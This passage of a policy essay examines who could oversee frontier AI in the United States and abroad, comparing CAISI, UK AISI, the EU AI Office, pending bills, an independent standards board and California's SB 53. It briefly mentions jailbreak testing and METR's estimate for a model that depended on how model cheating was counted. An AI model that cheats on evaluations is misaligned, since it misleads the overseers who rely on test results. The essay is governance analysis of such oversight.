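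Even employees who win their cases may not get their jobs back. Bednar describes a case in which a judge found that the administration had illegally fired thousands of new employees but refused to reinstate them, because many had found other work and their agencies had changed. Other employees leave before anyone fires them, or keep quiet. In a recent survey, 22.5 percent of federal employees were confident that they could report lawbreaking without retaliation, compared with 72 percent in 2024. The questions were not identical, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond, but these factors could hardly explain the whole difference. An AI tester who fears retaliation is less likely to report that the president's favourite model failed. Civil service law therefore slows a determined president but may not stop him.

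The FTC still has a legal duty to enforce the same laws. But a president can leave seats empty until an agency has too few members to act, and courts rarely order officials to prosecute more companies.

The effect of a paralysed AI agency would depend on how Congress wrote the law. If developers could release a system unless the agency objected, as drug companies could under the 1938 drug law, an agency that stopped working would let everything through. If developers needed the agency's approval first, as drug companies have since 1962, they would soon demand that a president who had disabled the agency repair it.

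An agency's rules stay in force after the president dismisses its head. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's attempt to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, because the agency responsible had not given adequate reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies. It suggests that Congress could also require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a bare majority to agree, before a commission acts. Either rule would make it harder for one party to control the commission, but also harder for the commission to act in an emergency.

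These procedures are probably the strongest remaining restraint on a president who wants to change a published rule, but they are much weaker when he avoids rules altogether. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the main law on agency procedure does not apply to the president personally, so he has fewer procedures to follow when he does more of the oversight himself, through phone calls and informal agreements.

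In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what the law means, though they may still learn from the agency's experience. Congress can still expressly leave a question to the agency.

The *Loper Bright* decision weakens both an AI agency and a president when they rely on an old or vague law. In the president's case, judges would not have to defer to the Commerce Department's theory that using a model over the internet counts as an export. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review, and judges still tend to accept an agency's factual findings, such as whether a jailbreak works, if the evidence supports them.

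Courts are better at stopping excessive oversight than at correcting neglect. A company can sue over a ban, but a person who fears a dangerous model would usually struggle to show a court that the government's inaction had injured them. Slaughter's case took 15 months, and Anthropic could have released several more models in that time.

A president can't spend money that Congress hasn't provided, so Trump would need Congress to fund a large new AI agency. It is harder for Congress to make a president spend money than to stop him from spending it. In 2025 Trump cancelled $4.9 billion in foreign aid with a "pocket rescission", a request that Congress cancel funds made so late in the financial year that they expire before it can act. *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services, in Defiance of the Law* (2026), a critical commentary in The UnPopulist,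 reports that the Supreme Court let the cancellation stand. The Court held that the plaintiffs probably couldn't sue, and never decided whether the tactic was legal.

On 25 September 2026, five days before the financial year ended, the White House announced that it was using the tactic again. CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress* (2026) reports that lawmakers in both parties have called the tactic illegal. But *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) notes that courts often can't review spending decisions. A president hostile to an AI testing office could therefore withhold the money Congress had approved for it.

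### Directing an agency or replacing it

The arguments for presidential control mostly support only letting a president direct an expert agency, not replace it. A president who directs the agency chooses its head, sets its priorities and makes the value judgements, while its staff test models and report what they find. If he replaces the agency with his own judgement, he has to decide for himself what the facts are or rely on whoever happens to tell him.

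| Argument | If the president directs an expert agency | If the president replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Testers can warn him early, and he can act the same day | He can act quickly, but only after someone else finds the danger |
| Accountability | Voters can compare his decision with the published findings | Voters can't easily tell good judgement from luck |
| Knowledge gives no right to rule | Elected people keep control of the experts | A claim based on his own intelligence fails too |
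| Capture | He can appoint a reformer such as Kahn | Companies need to win over only him |
| National security | He can combine secret intelligence with test results | He has the intelligence but not the tests |

Even the majority in *Slaughter* assumed that a president would have expert help. Roberts quoted George Washington's remark that one man could not do "all the great business of the State", and his argument for letting presidents dismiss officials assumes that they need them. Bednar adds that an agency's capacity matters more than presidential control in determining whether a president achieves his aims. So a president who wants to dominate the AI industry has his own reasons to employ good testers.

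However, a president can go from directing an agency to replacing its judgement with his own without changing any law. If he fires its head over an unwelcome test result, the next head may make sure the tests come out differently. The *Slaughter* ruling makes such a firing legal at most agencies. Congress could make the firing less useful by requiring staff to publish their test results before the president or the agency head decides how to respond.

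Regulatory capture is the only argument that sometimes justifies abolishing an agency, because a regulator that mainly protects established companies may be worse than none. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes, was probably such a case. But when Congress closed the board, it left aviation safety with the FAA.

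## Which institutions could oversee AI, and what would each need?

A president can direct an expert AI agency only if a good one exists. The histories of nuclear power, aviation and medicines suggest five criteria for judging a candidate. The first is expertise, which means having staff who can tell a sound test from a misleading one. The second is capacity, which means having enough of these staff, with the money, computers and access to examine every important model in time. The third is the legal power to act when a company refuses to cooperate. The fourth is independence from both the president and the industry, because Turkey's central bank gave way to the president and the Atomic Energy Commission gave way to the nuclear industry. The fifth is accountability, which means that someone outside the agency can find out what it did and correct it.

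These criteria conflict. Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, recalls that in 2008 the people who understood the derivatives behind the financial crash worked almost exclusively inside the failing firms. AI expertise is similarly concentrated, so an expert overseer will have to hire from the industry and lose some independence. An overseer whom nobody can dismiss is also harder to hold to account.

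### The bodies that already exist

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, gets access to models through agreements with their developers. In May 2026 it announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Meta was not among the five, though *Washington just became AI's pre-deployment regulator* (stephenvantran, 2026) called this a clean sweep of the major American developers. CAISI can't enforce these agreements and has no power of its own to stop a release.

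CAISI is also poorly funded. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2026 financial year. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, while Anthropic and OpenAI advertise research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, describes CAISI as sidelined and short of talent. It cites the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI.

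No statute protects CAISI, so a commerce secretary could close it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the centre into law and authorise its funding. The office of Representative George Whitesides says his separate bill would let CAISI request companies' internal figures on AI-driven development, including how much of the work happens without human review. Companies have good commercial reasons to hide those figures, so a right to request them may not achieve much.

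Britain's AISI is much better equipped. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, roughly nine times CAISI's allocation. It pays some specialists up to £145,000 by adding an allowance to the normal civil service salary. They could earn far more in industry, but AISI can offer them the chance to test unreleased models from several rival companies, which no developer can. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

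AISI mainly lacks legal power, so Anthropic could decline to hand over Mythos 5.1. Because it relies on invitations to test models, AISI also has a reason to be tactful about what it finds, although it has published some embarrassing results. Parliament could give it a right to test models before companies release them in Britain, but some companies might then launch there later or not at all.

The European Commission has the legal power that CAISI and AISI lack. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model and its source code directly, and appoint outside experts to help. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission can then tell the developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in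 the EU. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover an accident like the Hugging Face attack.

The AI Office is also thinly staffed for its job. It had about 125 people in 2025, and many of them fund research or promote the use of AI. The EU hires mostly its own citizens, on fixed pay grades, which rules out many of the best candidates. The Commission has tried to make up for this with a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. An American president can't fire EU officials, but Trump has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. The Commission might hesitate to block an American model if it expected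 a trade war.

### Who would decide under the American proposals

In an August 2026 letter, senators were still asking the administration which agencies and officials decided on model releases, and under what legal authority (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had proposed three detailed bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

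**The FRONTIER Act** would rely on private inspectors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July. Trahan has since revised it. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes a July version of the bill that would require each of the largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company's precautions were acceptable, which the bill defines as good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Elena Kagan argued that elected leaders should make value judgements of this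 kind, but under the bill a private firm would make the initial judgement.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The secretary could then suspend the model, including its use inside the company, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. A president who wanted to send another letter like the one about Claude Fable 5 would have to meet these conditions or rely on other grounds.

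The July bill gave the new regulator few resources and limited powers. According to the LessWrong post, the bill created the office in one line of its definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge without Senate confirmation, and that official would have 180 days to write the main rules, with no authorised budget or special hiring powers. An earlier draft, which the Foundation for American Innovation puts at nearly 300 pages, had authorised $100 million a year for three years and higher pay for technical experts. Under the July bill, the official could raise the computing threshold that brings a model under the law but not lower it, although developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computing.

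Supporters of private verifiers think such verifiers would solve a problem that more money for CAISI would not. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, as expecting a competitive market of verifiers to keep up with the technology better than fixed rules would. Verifiers could also pay industry salaries.

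But the Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government itself might test their models faster and more independently. Five customers probably wouldn't support much of a market for verifiers, and a verifier with two of them as clients could lose half its income by upsetting one.

**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, goes further by requiring developers to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would supply the evidence. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. For example, the Center for American Progress cites a July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6. Putting the practice into law would at least give companies a known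 procedure and a decision they could challenge.

**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government testers inside AI companies, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. The testers would examine models before internal use and before release, and the commerce secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require humans to oversee the work, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

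This design depends heavily on staff. Ten testers at each of five companies would cost $15 million a year, assuming $300,000 per tester for pay and other costs. That is more than CAISI's allocation for 2026. The testers would also need computers, secure offices and colleagues to check their work.

Delay is another problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028, four months before a new president took office. Congress would therefore be designing an agency mainly for a president who had not yet been elected.

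Under all three bills, the Commerce Department would make the final decision, and the president can fire its secretary. A court could also overrule the department, but usually only after a company had sued.

John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has a less developed plan for an office that could block a model's release. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported in October that his bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar seemed far from a deal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes what seems to be the same effort. That draft would also override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The office would need its own testers. Otherwise it would have to rely on evidence from the companies it was judging.

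The Treasury wants an AI version of FINRA, the private body that licenses and disciplines American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by fees from the firms it oversees, and it can fine them or expel them from the business. The Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official, who could presumably overrule it. Its member firms could supply the expertise and pay for good staff. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can expel one without losing much of its funding, while an AI body that expelled OpenAI might lose a fifth of its budget.

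Industry is also trying to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic had earlier proposed letting the government block models that failed its tests. Congress should therefore judge a company's proposal by its text, even when the company has a reputation for caution.

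### A standards board outside the government

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that all these federal plans have the same flaw, because any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House after *Trump v. Slaughter*. He calls Thune's office "an implementer wearing an oversight badge". He would rather have an independent board write a standard for AI developers and outside auditors check that they follow it.

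Gadinis begins with what companies already do. They publish safety frameworks and system cards, and let outsiders test some models. Microsoft's internal reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. But a company can't provide an independent person to confirm that it followed its own procedures. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to check the chief executive, but Gadinis notes that it collapsed when it tried to do so.

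He takes his model from accounting. In 1973 accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write international standards, and for about 25 years it was, in his word, a club. It reformed after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise its rules. From 2001 the members of the board that replaced it worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. The United States uses a separate board with a similar design.

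This model is attractive for AI because a president couldn't fire the board's members, the board could pay well, and several countries could adopt the same standard. But the accounting system depends on governments much more than Gadinis suggests. The club reformed because a federal agency pressured it, and companies pay for audits because the law requires them to. The SEC also appoints the body that inspects auditors, and in December 2017 it replaced all five members at once. Jay Clayton, now head of the Super Intelligence Force, chaired the SEC at the time.

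Politicians can put pressure on a standards board without firing its members. In October 2008, as banks were failing, European governments wanted to let them avoid reporting some of their losses. The International Accounting Standards Board changed its rule within days and skipped its usual public consultation. An AI board that called a popular model unsafe could expect similar pressure.

The auditors' dependence on their clients is a bigger weakness. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Losing Enron would have been expensive, and Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts.

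There is good experimental evidence that this problem can be fixed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and the auditors often reported falsely that a plant met the limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to make such false reports, and the plants then polluted less. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund and let someone else choose their auditors. With so few developers, the auditors would still depend on the industry as a whole, but no single company could punish them for an honest report.

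Gadinis's plan also needs a standard for auditors to apply. Accountants disagree about many things, but they agree on how to count cash. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so an auditor would not know which figure to accept. An international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, has existed since 2023, and Anthropic is certified under it. However, it covers whether a company has sensible procedures, not whether a model is too dangerous to release.

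An auditor could already check simpler things, such as whether a company ran the tests it had promised, reported bad results to its board and kept its monitoring switched on. These checks would be useful after the Hugging Face attack. However, a company could pass such an audit even if its tests measured very little.

Auditors may be in place before the government has a standard for them to apply. The White House accord of September requires developers to have outside auditors, and the Super Intelligence Force has given developers until 31 December to hire them. If each company agrees its own checklist with its own auditor, the reports will be hard to compare, and companies will have a reason to choose the most lenient auditor.

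Even a perfect auditor could only report that a model was unsafe. Someone with legal power would have to stop it, and in the United States that person would probably work for the president. Gadinis's board would therefore work best alongside a federal regulator, by making it harder for the regulator to ignore evidence that a model is unsafe.

### California

California can enforce rules on AI developers without the president's approval. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, grew out of a "trust, but verify" report by experts Governor Gavin Newsom had convened, according to *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report a serious incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives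 are in immediate danger. Gadinis adds that California registered AI auditors in September, although they too lack an agreed standard.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger. This may be its most useful part, because overseers depend so much on insiders. In October OpenAI fired three employees, and Hashim and Irwin quote one who believed the reason was "prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. One employee's account doesn't establish why OpenAI fired them, but staff who fear losing their jobs will be slower to report.

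Other states have followed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Because most frontier developers are based in California and sell across the country, a few states can influence the whole American industry.

California's governor and attorney general answer to its voters, so a president can't fire them. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI over 80 incidents suggests they are willing to act. They aren't wholly independent of industry, since the state collects a lot of tax from people who own technology shares.

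SB 53 has serious limits, though. It doesn't let California test a model before release or block it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. California also has no access to secret intelligence about foreign models.

The definitions also leave gaps. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths or damage would come from a single incident. If a model helped with a thousand separate attacks on hospitals, each doing $2 million of damage, the $2 billion total might therefore not qualify. The June federal draft left out the single-incident condition, but the July FRONTIER Act put it back.

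Congress could also override state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state rules. The December bills would leave stronger state laws in place, while the Senate negotiators' draft would replace them. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

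Companies reasonably object to following fifty different sets of rules. But if Congress removed the state laws and a president then neglected the federal one, nobody in the United States would be left to enforce either.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Expertise | Capacity | Legal power | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Good, but losing people | Very small | None of its own | Weak from the president | Commerce secretary |
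| UK AISI | Very good | Strong | None | Free of the president, but needs companies' consent | British ministers |
| EU AI Office | Growing | Thin for its duties | Strong within the EU | Free of the president, but exposed to trade threats | Commission and EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | No budget in the July version | Emergency orders | Weak from both | Hearings, courts |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | New regulator to build | Approval before release | Weak from both | Commerce secretary, courts |
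| SAFE AI Act | Government testers | Needs many more staff | Standards, blocking, limits on growth | Weak from the president | Commerce secretary, courts |
| Thune's office | Would have to hire | New office to build | Blocking releases | Weak from the president | The president, courts |
| Treasury's plan | From industry | Members could pay | Depends on the law | Weak from both | A Treasury official |
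| Gadinis's board | Good on procedures | Could pay market salaries | None unless governments adopt its standard | Better from the president, doubtful from industry | Regulators who approve its members |
| California | Limited | Small | Disclosure and modest fines | Free of the president | State voters and courts |

The American designs that allow a model to be blocked all give the president a way to control that decision. Congress probably can't prevent this after *Slaughter*, but it could have a separate body test models and leave the commerce secretary to decide whether to block them. The head of the testing body might keep some protection from dismissal.

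A testing body like this would need steady funding, salaries closer to AISI's or higher, and a legal right to see models before companies use them internally, which CAISI lacks. The abandoned draft's $100 million a year is large compared with CAISI's current allocation. Over three years, though, the $300 million total is 3 percent of what a single company would have to spend on AI to count as "very large" under the July FRONTIER Act.
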